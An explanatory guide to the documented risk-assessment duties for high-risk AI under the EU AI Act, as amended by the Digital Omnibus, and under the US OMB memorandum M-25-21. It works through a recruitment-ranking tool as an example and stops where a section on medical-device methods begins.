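# Documented risk assessment requirements for high-risk AI systems under EU and US rules

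## The two sets of rules and whom they bind

A documented risk assessment for an AI system is a written account of how the system could harm people, how likely and serious that harm is, and what the people responsible did to reduce it. Two sets of rules now require one. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires it of companies that build certain AI systems and of some organisations that use them. In the United States, White House instructions require it of federal agencies for the AI they use themselves. A software company in Ohio with customers in Lyon may therefore have to produce extensive documentation for European authorities but have no comparable duty under the US executive orders.

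### Product-safety law, applied to software

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its design comes from EU product-safety law, which covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer studies the dangers of its product before selling it, checks the product against the legal requirements, signs a declaration that it meets them and keeps the evidence on file. Most products don't need a regulator's approval in advance; authorities inspect products already on sale. The AI Act applies this approach to software and requires the manufacturer to consider fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, as well as health and safety.

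Whether an AI system faces the heaviest duties depends mostly on its intended purpose, meaning the use for which its maker designs and offers it, and much less on its technology. A program that ranks texts by relevance attracts few duties when a shop uses it to sort customer emails. If the maker sells the same program to employers for ranking job applicants, it becomes high-risk because recruitment is on the list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act. That list also includes certain uses in education, credit, law enforcement, biometrics and critical infrastructure. An AI system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product. Both routes have tests and exceptions that a company must work through to determine whether its system is high-risk.

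According to the law firm Cooley, the EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market or whose systems produce output used in the EU.

The Act's requirements are broad. For example, a company must reduce risks as far as is technically feasible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for either. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. European standardisation organisations write them at the European Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but a company that does not follow one must show compliance itself, with no agreed measure of how much testing or documentation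 is enough.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a software firm sells a system that ranks job applications, and a city council buys it to fill its vacancies. The firm is the *provider* because it developed the system and places it on the market under its own name. The council is the *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. The system is *high-risk* because ranking applicants is an Annex III use.

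These roles can shift. If the council repurposed an ordinary text-sorting tool for recruitment, it would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's documentation duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original firm would then have to supply technical documentation and warn of known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out any change of its tool into a high-risk system.

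The firm's training data contain few applicants over fifty. This is a *hazard*, meaning a potential source of harm. The *risk*, as Article 3(2) defines it, is the combination of the probability that the system will rank older applicants too low and the severity of what they lose when it does. The firm adds data and retrains the system, and the risk that remains is the *residual risk*. Before testing, the firm had written down how large a gap between age groups it would tolerate. Such rules, fixed in advance, are *risk acceptability criteria*. The measured gap is *objective evidence*, meaning data from observation, measurement or testing that support a claim.

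The *risk management file* consists of the lists of hazards, the test logs and the signed decisions. The *technical documentation* is the wider file in which the firm describes the system and shows that it meets the Act's requirements. Annex IV prescribes its contents. These files may include a *graded score*, such as a rating of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the danger to older applicants. Separate ratings for discrimination, privacy and security are *per-dimension scores*.

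Before the first sale, the firm must complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that the system meets the requirements. For recruitment software, the firm does this itself. A *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task, can be involved in assessing AI in regulated products and, among the Annex III uses, currently only biometric systems. Once the system is on sale, a *market surveillance authority* can demand the documentation. As a public body, the council must complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA) before it first uses the system.

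### When the EU rules apply

The Act's duties take effect in stages. Bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February 2025, and rules for general-purpose models (large models that other products are built on) followed on 2 August 2025. The high-risk rules, which contain nearly all the documentation duties, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A new law postponed both start dates days before the August 2026 deadline.

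That law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The signed text of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrites Article 113 of the AI Act so that the high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, links the signed text to the Official Journal entry. Cooley and another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), give the same two dates for the obligations in their summaries of the published regulation.

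The legislators explain in the preamble that standards, guidance and the national authorities that would have to supervise the rules were all late. They concluded that starting on time risked raising compliance costs by more than the original date could justify. Cooley says organisations would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also treats the technical standards as one of the causes of the extension.

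The new dates apply even if the standards are late, because Article 113 sets fixed calendar dates and the preamble only urges the Commission to have the supporting material ready in time. A provider that puts off its risk assessment until a standard appears could reach December 2027 with neither a standard nor an assessment. Lewis Silkin advises against treating the extension as a reason to delay, since the underlying duties are unchanged and take considerable time to meet.

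Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system whose first unit went on sale before the relevant date is exempt from the new obligations until its design changes significantly. The firm in the example could therefore go on selling an unchanged 2026 version to private employers in 2029. If a system is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes. Cooley's table of deadlines lists 2030 as though it covered every high-risk system for public authorities. That is too broad, because the 2030 deadline appears in a provision about older systems. A recruitment system first sold to a council in January 2028 must comply from the start.

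The AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. For products under the laws in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, the requirements are to come through each sector's own legislation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. These should apply by 2 August 2028.

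The duties may shrink even for products in Section A. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as a given AI Act requirement, and to limit that requirement accordingly. (Orrick puts this deadline in 2028, but the date in the regulation is 2027.) A maker of medical devices may therefore not know until mid-2027 exactly which parts of the AI Act file it can leave out.

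### What a US executive order can require

An executive order is a directive from the President that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains. It directly binds the Department of Labor, but not a software company. To make a private firm write a risk assessment, the federal government needs a statute, a regulation based on one, or a contract the firm has signed.

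The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issues memoranda that turn the President's orders on AI into instructions for agencies. OMB's central category is *high-impact AI*, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. If a benefits agency planned to rely mainly on a program's output to decide whose payments to stop, the program would be high-impact AI, and the agency would have to complete an *AI impact assessment* before deploying it.

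The relevant orders and instructions have changed quickly:

- On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying primarily to government.
- On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked that order, through Executive Order 14148.
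- On 23 January 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI and told officials to review what agencies had done under the Biden order.
- On 3 April 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-25-21, the source of the present AI impact assessment.
- On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of government systems and of advanced AI models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that it expands voluntary oversight of such models and stops short of licensing or preclearance.
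- On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents.

The detailed requirements in M-25-21 may not outlast the present administration. A new president can rewrite the memo, and the Biden order lasted less than fifteen months. The general duty is more secure because Congress put part of it into statute, which only Congress can repeal. According to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*, the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI, and the Advancing American AI Act requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses and adopt risk-management practices.

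### The change of name in September 2026

The order of 29 September 2026, made public by the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents.

The order that rebranded artificial intelligence as "Super Intelligence" did not change the legal definition. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the order as defining Super Intelligence as the "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) relies on the same section. The definition covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, can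 make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It therefore includes even a simple program that scores benefit claims, although engineers normally reserve the term "superintelligence" for machines that outperform the best human minds.

The definition could still change. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. That deadline passed on 28 November 2026, but a draft has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

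The change of term is mainly a practical problem for people assembling or checking a file, who need to search government records for both terms. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term, as Stanciuc notes, so a contract from 2025 and an agency report from December 2026 may use different names for the same system. Giella found both terms on a single State Department page. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

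### Who must write what

The table lists the main documents. The EU dates come from the amended Act. The US date is the end of the 365 days that M-25-21 gave agencies to document their safeguards for high-impact AI.

| Who writes | What | For whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of an Annex III high-risk system | Risk management file and technical documentation | National authorities, and a notified body where one takes part | 2 December 2027 |
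| Provider of a system in an Annex III area that it judges not to be high-risk | Written assessment giving the reasons | National authorities, on request | 2 December 2027 |
| Public bodies and certain other deployers of Annex III systems | FRIA, before first use | Market surveillance authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider of high-risk AI in a product under Annex I, Section A | Risk management file and technical documentation, which it may combine with the product's own file | National authorities, and a notified body where one takes part | 2 August 2028 |
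| Manufacturer of machinery with high-risk AI | Documents that the Commission has yet to specify under the Machinery Regulation | Authorities and bodies under that regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Provider or deployer of an older, unchanged high-risk system intended for public authorities | The documents that the Act requires for that kind of system | As for newer systems | 2 August 2030 |
| US federal agency using high-impact AI | AI impact assessment, before deployment | The agency's own responsible officials, and OMB on request | 3 April 2026 |
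| Private company in the United States | Nothing under the current executive orders alone; contracts and other laws may require documents | The contracting agency or the relevant regulator | Depends on the contract or law |

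## Deciding that a system is high-risk, and recording the decision

Before writing a full risk assessment, a provider or federal agency must decide whether its system requires one, which itself involves a smaller assessment of risk. In both the EU and the US, the organisation that would have to meet the requirements makes the initial decision, and in some cases it must record its reasons in writing.

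Article 6 of the AI Act sets out the EU test for whether a system is high-risk. The most detailed guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines had been due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission took comments until 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them needs a file explaining why. That file should also record which version the provider used, since the Commission may change its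 examples.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system that is a safety component of an Annex I product, or is itself such a product, is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check by an outside body).

The Digital Omnibus changed the definition of a safety component. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves only non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not count.

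Orrick calls this a narrower test, but a component still qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker therefore has to consider how the component can fail as well as what it is for. Software that assigns lift cars to floors to cut waiting times would normally count as performance optimisation. If it also controlled when the doors close, a malfunction could injure someone, and the maker could no longer rely on the exclusion.

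Under the Omnibus, a product does not meet the outside-assessment condition if it needs that assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. If the product's own law lets the maker follow harmonised standards instead of using a notified body, the maker keeps that choice after adding high-risk AI.

### The uses listed in Annex III

Annex III covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and lists specific uses within each. A system in one of these areas is high-risk only if it also has a listed use. For example, software that answers new employees' questions about training and company policy belongs to the employment area, but the European Commission places it outside the recruitment use because hiring is already over.

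Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider defines. The European Commission determines that purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation, as well as its contract terms. If these present a general-purpose tool as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose includes those uses. For example, a provider whose advertising shows recruiters using the product cannot rely on terms of service that forbid its use in recruitment.

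Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list either, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that comes with high-risk status rather than a way to avoid it. A provider also cannot avoid that status by splitting a system into modules that look harmless separately. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

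### The four exemptions in Article 6(3)

A system with a listed use can still be exempt from high-risk status if it meets at least one of four conditions in Article 6(3). This exemption applies only to Annex III systems, not to AI in regulated products. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

| Condition: the system is intended to | Example that can qualify | Example that does not |
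|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Checking a person's decision and proposing a substantially different one |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
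| Perform a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision on an individual case |

In most of these examples, the classification depends on whether the system evaluates the individual case. A tool that puts documents into fixed folders can avoid being classified as high-risk, but one that scores or ranks them probably cannot.

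The Commission regards the four conditions as exhaustive and wants providers to interpret them narrowly. It recognises no separate exemption for a system just because its provider judges the risk to be low. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, reads the draft the same way. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes the conditions more loosely, as indications that a system poses no significant risk.

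This difference matters to providers that rely on risk scores. If a provider scores a CV-ranking tool 1 out of 5 for every kind of harm in its internal assessment, the tool is still high-risk on the Commission's reading, because a low score is not one of the four conditions. A system that meets a condition can be exempt from high-risk status even if some risk remains. A provider would be unwise to rely on the looser reading if the authorities start from the Commission's.

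### Why profiling rules out an exemption

A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. AI processing is always automated, so the provider has to determine whether the system uses personal data and whether it is meant to evaluate someone.

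Predicting from people's records how well they would do a job is profiling, while grouping them by age or height may not be. The person evaluated can be someone other than the applicant. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for hiring decisions that depart from company policy could qualify for the exemption as detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. An audit of past hiring decisions that uses only anonymised data can keep the exemption.

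This rule probably makes many Annex III systems ineligible for the exemption, because many of the listed uses, such as credit scoring and candidate selection, are meant to evaluate people.

### Two recruitment tools and their records

Under Article 6(4), a provider that claims an exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. It must also register the system in a public EU database. The Commission's draft lists four things the assessment should contain.

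Suppose a firm sells a tool that extracts qualifications and employment dates from CVs and files them in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission gives almost exactly this tool as an example of an exempt system. The firm's record could read as follows:

- **Intended purpose:** the tool extracts facts from CVs received for a vacancy and files them under fixed headings.
- **Why the system is on the list:** an employer uses it to process job applications, which is a recruitment use under Annex III.
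- **Which condition applies, and why:** the tool performs a narrow procedural task, because it copies and files information without rating it.
- **Why the system does not profile people:** it processes personal data but draws no conclusion about any applicant's ability or suitability.

The firm should not copy its legal reference from the Commission's draft, which calls this tool a narrow procedural task but cites Article 6(3)(d), the provision on preparatory tasks. Article 6(3)(a) covers procedural tasks. Both conditions can apply to work done before an assessment begins, so the firm could claim both if it explains each.

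A small change to the product could invalidate the record. If the firm added a "best match" button that ranked applicants by suitability, the tool would be evaluating them, and both the procedural argument and the statement on profiling would fail.

A second firm sells a tool that compares CVs with a job description and shows recruiters the five best candidates. Recruiters can overrule it. The Commission classifies such a tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision, whoever makes the final choice. The firm cannot claim an exemption, so it writes no exemption record. It describes the tool's intended purpose in its technical documentation and takes on all the provider duties, including keeping a risk management file.

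The four-part record is an argument about what the system does. It contains no estimate of how probable or severe any harm is, although the Act defines risk by those two quantities. A provider may attach risk scores, but they would not address any of the four points.

A provider must keep this record only if its system has a listed use but is exempt from high-risk status under Article 6(3). A provider that concludes its product has no listed use does not need the record, but a short note of the reasons is still worth keeping because market surveillance authorities supervise that judgement too.

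The Commission's Omnibus proposal would have abolished the registration of exempt systems, but Parliament and the Council kept it and reduced the information that providers must enter. The European Union gives market surveillance and public accountability as the reasons for keeping the register. It also confirms that national authorities should be able to request the underlying assessment. The Commission encourages deployers to consult the database before they buy a system.

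### The "principal basis" test in US agencies

The US test is in M-25-21, whose full title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). The director of OMB addressed it to all executive agencies. The memorandum defines high-impact AI by whether its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. The protected interests include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, employment or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure.

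The wording allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, but the memo does not specify how much weight an output needs to count as one. As in the EU, having a human decision-maker does not rule out the classification, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The US threshold still looks higher. Under the Commission's draft, a tool that evaluates job candidates is on the list if it "appreciably influences" the process. If a hiring panel used an AI score as one minor factor among many, the tool could be high-risk in the EU without being high-impact in the US.

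The memo lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include:

- safety-critical functions of infrastructure and government facilities
- movements of robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people
- diagnosis and treatment of patients
- risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and immigration
- limits on the reach of protected speech
- eligibility for federal benefits, and detection of benefit fraud
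- federal hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal

A use that is not on the list can still be high-impact if it meets the definition. The memo does not cover systems that form part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its rules on high-impact AI.

To rebut the presumption, an appropriate official must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing of the determination that a particular use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer keeps a central record of determinations, gives them to OMB on request and can reverse them at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification, or state that it has made none. The memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to publish this. It imposes the same publication duty for waivers, which let an agency skip particular safeguards.

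If a federal agency used the two recruitment tools for its own vacancies, both might count as pre-employment screening, which is on the list. The ranking tool would be high-impact if officials drew up shortlists mainly from its output, and the agency would then need an AI impact assessment. For the filing tool, an official could tell the Chief AI Officer in writing that staff read and judge the applications themselves. The memo requires nothing in that document beyond the determination, but a useful one would also describe the tool's output, the decision it contributes to and the other material officials rely on.

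The memo is unclear about when this paperwork is required. One passage requires a written determination for any use in a listed category that the agency considers not to be high-impact. Under the introduction to the list, however, a use is presumed to be high-impact only where the AI "serves as a principal basis" for a decision. An agency could therefore argue that its filing tool was never on the list and needs no determination. The public would then have no summary to examine, and this reading fits poorly with the memo's instruction to document exceptions.

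Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum safeguards, including the impact assessment, even if the use is high-impact. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it and track it centrally. Where possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. The agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so the officer who certifies the pilot largely decides what counts as "limited".

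### Who checks the decision

Once a provider has validly exempted a system under the EU rules, deployers are also free of their high-risk duties, so a council that buys the system does not have to write a FRIA. Both provider and deployer therefore gain from a low classification. Gasiola and colleagues warn that such incentives could lead to "risk hacking", in which companies adjust what they measure to obtain a lower risk level.

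US agencies face a similar conflict. The official who wants to use a tool may also write the determination, which then goes to a Chief AI Officer whose duties under M-25-21 include promoting AI adoption.

In the EU, a market surveillance authority can re-examine the classification, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and penalize a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them. M-25-21 provides for no fines and gives the public no rights to enforce. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards, but it is mostly up to the agency and OMB to notice violations. But US agencies must publish a justification for each determination, while an EU provider has to give its full assessment only to an authority that asks for it.

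## The provider's risk assessment under Article 9 of the AI Act

The firm whose tool shows recruiters the five best candidates cannot claim an exemption, so it must assess the tool's risks in full. Article 9 requires the firm to establish, implement, document and maintain a *risk management system*. This process must continue for as long as the tool exists, with regular reviews and updates, so a single report written before launch is not enough.

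The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty but did not change its content. The European Commission's web page *Article 9*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no part of the article as amended.

The Act requires providers to document the process but prescribes no forms. The last column of this table therefore lists records that would show a provider had taken each step.

| Step | What it takes in | What it leaves in writing |
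|---|---|---|
| Identify and analyse risks, Article 9(2)(a) | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in intended use | A list of hazards, the harm each could cause and the people it could affect |
| Estimate and evaluate them, 9(2)(b) | Intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | The probability and severity of each harm, with the evidence for both |
| Add later evidence, 9(2)(c) | Other risks that appear in data collected after the sale | Dated changes to the list and the estimates |
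| Choose measures, 9(2)(d) and 9(5) | Design changes first, then controls, then information and training | Each measure, the hazard it addresses and the reason for not going further |
| Judge the residual risk, 9(5) | Each hazard, and the system as a whole | A reasoned decision on each hazard and another on the whole system |
| Test, 9(6) to 9(8) | Performance against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand | A dated test plan, the results and a comparison of the two |

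A provider that already runs an internal risk process under another EU law, as makers of medical devices do, may combine the two processes.

### Identifying the risks

The Act does not define "known" or "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A sensible reading includes any risk a provider could discover with reasonable effort, for example from published reports of incidents involving similar products. Researchers and journalists have written about biased hiring software for years, so the firm could hardly call age bias unforeseeable.

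Lists of risk types can help a provider look for a wider range of risks. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several. One, the AI Risk Repository, sorts risks by cause and by domain. Its seven domains include discrimination, privacy and security, malicious use, and human-computer interaction. Going through them, the firm might notice that CVs often reveal illnesses, that applicants could hide text in a CV to raise their rank, and that busy recruiters may never look past the top five applicants.

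A completed checklist is weak evidence that the firm identified every risk. Irigoyen and colleagues conclude that current assessment methods are often theoretical or specific to one field, and that few have been tested across different kinds of organisation.

The provider must also consider whether its system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. If employers use the ranking tool to fill apprenticeships, some applicants will be minors, and the file should cover them.

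Article 9(3) limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The firm must deal with the risk that recruiters trust the ranking too much, because it could change the display or explain the tool's limits, but it need not assess the risk that an employer interviews older candidates and then rejects them out of prejudice. A warning to deployers counts as technical information, so few serious risks should be excluded on this ground, even though a literal reading of the paragraph would let a provider leave out the risks it can do least about. A provider that excludes a risk should write down why.

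### Estimating them, including the risks of misuse

For each risk, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm, then evaluates whether it needs to act. Article 9 prescribes no scale for either.

This step also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might use the ranking tool to decide which existing staff to dismiss. Another might connect it to an email program that automatically rejects everyone below fifth place.

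Article 9(2) can be read as requiring a provider to estimate the risks of misuse but not to address them, though this reading is weak. It relies on point (a), which mentions only intended use when it covers identifying risks, and point (d), which requires measures only for the risks identified under point (a). But Article 9(5) requires the provider to reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" under paragraph 2 as a whole. It is safer to list misuse risks from the start and handle them like the others.

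### Adding what happens after the sale

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how their products perform in use, and Article 9(2)(c) requires them to include the results in the risk assessment. This step extends beyond the intended use and foreseeable misuse covered by the earlier steps, so if the data show a use that nobody predicted, the provider must add it to the file.

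Suppose employers report that the tool gives low ranks to people returning from parental leave. The firm adds career breaks to its list of hazards, estimates the risk and repeats the remaining steps. VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), an article by a German technical association that also sells AI consulting, recommends using the system's event logs for this purpose. Logs would show how many people with career breaks the tool ranked low, including those who never complained.

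### Choosing measures in the legal order

Article 9(5) lists three kinds of measure. Applied to the shortage of older applicants in the training data, they would look like this:

1. The firm eliminates or reduces the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It adds CVs from older people, retrains the tool and stops it from using graduation years.
2. It adds controls for the risk that it cannot eliminate, such as an alert when the tool shortlists unusually few people over fifty.
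3. It tells deployers about the remaining gap and, where appropriate, trains their recruiters to check for it.

The wording of Article 9 suggests an order of priority among these measures, although VDE writes that the article sets none and that the order comes from standards. The second kind of measure is for risks "that cannot be eliminated", and a provider cannot know which risks those are until it has tried to eliminate them through design. The practical advice is the same either way, since VDE also wants providers to rely on information and training only as a last resort.

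The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks through design "as far as possible". The final text requires this only as far as technically feasible, which is less demanding, and does not mention cost. A provider that rejects an effective redesign purely because of cost might therefore not comply, although it could argue that words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" allow it to take cost into account.

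Measures can also interfere with each other, and Article 9(4) requires the provider to consider this. If the firm deletes all birth dates, it holds less personal data but can no longer easily measure how the tool treats older people. It might instead keep the dates in a separate test set that the ranking tool cannot use.

The provider must also consider the people who will operate the system. A warning about confidence intervals may be enough for a bank with its own data scientists, but a council's personnel officer will probably need plainer instructions and some training.

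### Judging the residual risk twice

Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge that the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system are both acceptable. A file is incomplete unless it contains both judgements.

The results can differ because small risks may fall on the same people. Suppose the firm judges three disadvantages acceptable: applicants over fifty are 2 percentage points less likely to reach the shortlist, those with career breaks also 2 points, and those with foreign degrees 3 points. A 55-year-old engineer who trained abroad and spent four years caring for a parent belongs to all three groups. If the effects add up, her chance of reaching the shortlist is 7 points lower, which the firm would not see by judging each disadvantage separately.

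If the tool protects personal data very well but ranks older people far too low, the good result on privacy cannot make up for the bad one on age, because the risk from each hazard must be acceptable on its own.

Article 9 does not define "acceptable" residual risk or specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Since the provider is responsible for meeting the requirements, it decides first, and a market surveillance authority can later disagree. VDE notes that the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the provider documents it and explains it in the instructions for use.

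### Testing against thresholds defined beforehand

Testing helps the provider choose risk management measures and shows whether the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. The provider may test at any point in development but must do so before the system goes on sale. It may also test under real-world conditions, subject to the rules in Article 60.

Article 9(8) requires "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is what the provider measures. The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold", but a natural reading is a limit that accounts for chance in the results.

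The firm could, for example, prepare 2,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of age. Before testing, it would decide that the tool may shortlist the younger version at most 2 percentage points more often than the older one. It would also require the whole 95% confidence interval for this gap, roughly the range of true gaps compatible with the test data, to lie below that limit.

In 74 pairs the tool shortlists only the younger version, and in 46 only the older one. In the rest it treats both alike. The measured gap is (74 − 46) / 2,000, or 1.4 percentage points. The tool fails because the confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.5 points, although the measured gap alone would pass.

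With 8,000 pairs and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 0.9 to 1.9 points and the tool would pass. The number of pairs therefore belongs in the test plan, along with the metric and the limit. If the firm keeps adding CVs after seeing the first result until the tool passes, it undermines its own threshold.

### The draft standard, prEN 18228

Article 9 leaves the provider to work out how to set such limits and who should approve them. A harmonised standard is supposed to help, and a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is preparing the candidate, prEN 18228. The May 2026 draft, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), is not yet a European Standard and may change without notice, according to its cover.

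Only the contents list, introduction, scope and some of the definitions are free to read. The rest is for sale, and *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists prices from €173.40.

According to its scope, the standard requires providers to set objective criteria for accepting risks but does not specify acceptable levels. Two firms with identical ranking tools could therefore choose limits of 1 and 3 percentage points, and the standard would not determine which is right.

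The provider cannot choose a limit based only on its own appetite for risk, because the draft defines acceptable risk by reference to "the current values of society". A separate annex covers objective evidence for the criteria. In the example, the firm might support its 2-point limit with measurements of how human recruiters treat the same pairs of CVs, published research on age bias and the views of organisations representing older workers. The definitions encourage this kind of consultation, including with "proxies" such as advocacy groups that speak for the people affected.

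The contents list also shows how the draft organises the work:

- Under the heading of management responsibilities, a policy governs how the provider establishes its acceptability criteria. There is one process for the criteria on residual risk and another for those on overall residual risk.
- A risk management plan and a risk management file each have their own clause. The test plan is a written document within the file.
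- Risk analysis begins with the intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the system's characteristics. It then identifies hazards and estimates risks.
- After evaluation and testing comes a "hierarchy of risk control". VDE describes it as safe design, then protective measures, then information and training, which matches the order in Article 9(5).
- The provider verifies that its measures work, evaluates the residual risk and checks that its risk control is complete. Overall residual risk has a clause of its own, followed by a review of the whole process and by work before and after the sale.

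VDE's description dates from February 2026, before the enquiry draft appeared, so details may have changed.

The requirements in prEN 18228 also include parts of prEN 18229-1, another draft standard, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A provider that wants to follow prEN 18228 will therefore need both documents.

### From a hazard to a harm

The draft's sample pages, available in iTeh Standards' online shop entry *AI Risk Management*, distinguish a *hazard* from a *hazardous situation*, which is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to one or more hazards. The draft also uses the term *risk scenario* for the course of events leading from a hazard to a hazardous situation.

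For the ranking tool, the hazard is the shortage of older people's CVs in the training data. In one scenario, an employer advertises a senior post that attracts many applicants over fifty. The hazardous situation arises when the tool scores their CVs using patterns it learned almost entirely from younger people's CVs. The harm occurs when it ranks a qualified applicant lower because of age.

Writing down the whole chain shows where a measure could break it. The firm can improve the data, tell employers not to use the tool for certain posts, or have a person read every CV from the group at risk. Writing down the chain also makes the probability estimate more realistic because, under the draft, probability includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm.

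A small gap can affect many people when the tool is widely used. If 100,000 people a year apply through it and a fifth of them are over fifty, a gap of 1.4 percentage points means that about 280 fewer older applicants are shortlisted than among the same number of younger people with equivalent CVs. Rejected applicants rarely learn how the tool ranked them, so most would have no chance to limit the harm.

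The draft also describes vulnerable groups broadly. They can include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, and the draft mentions job loss as a cause of temporary vulnerability. Many users of a job site would fit that description.

### A method from medical devices

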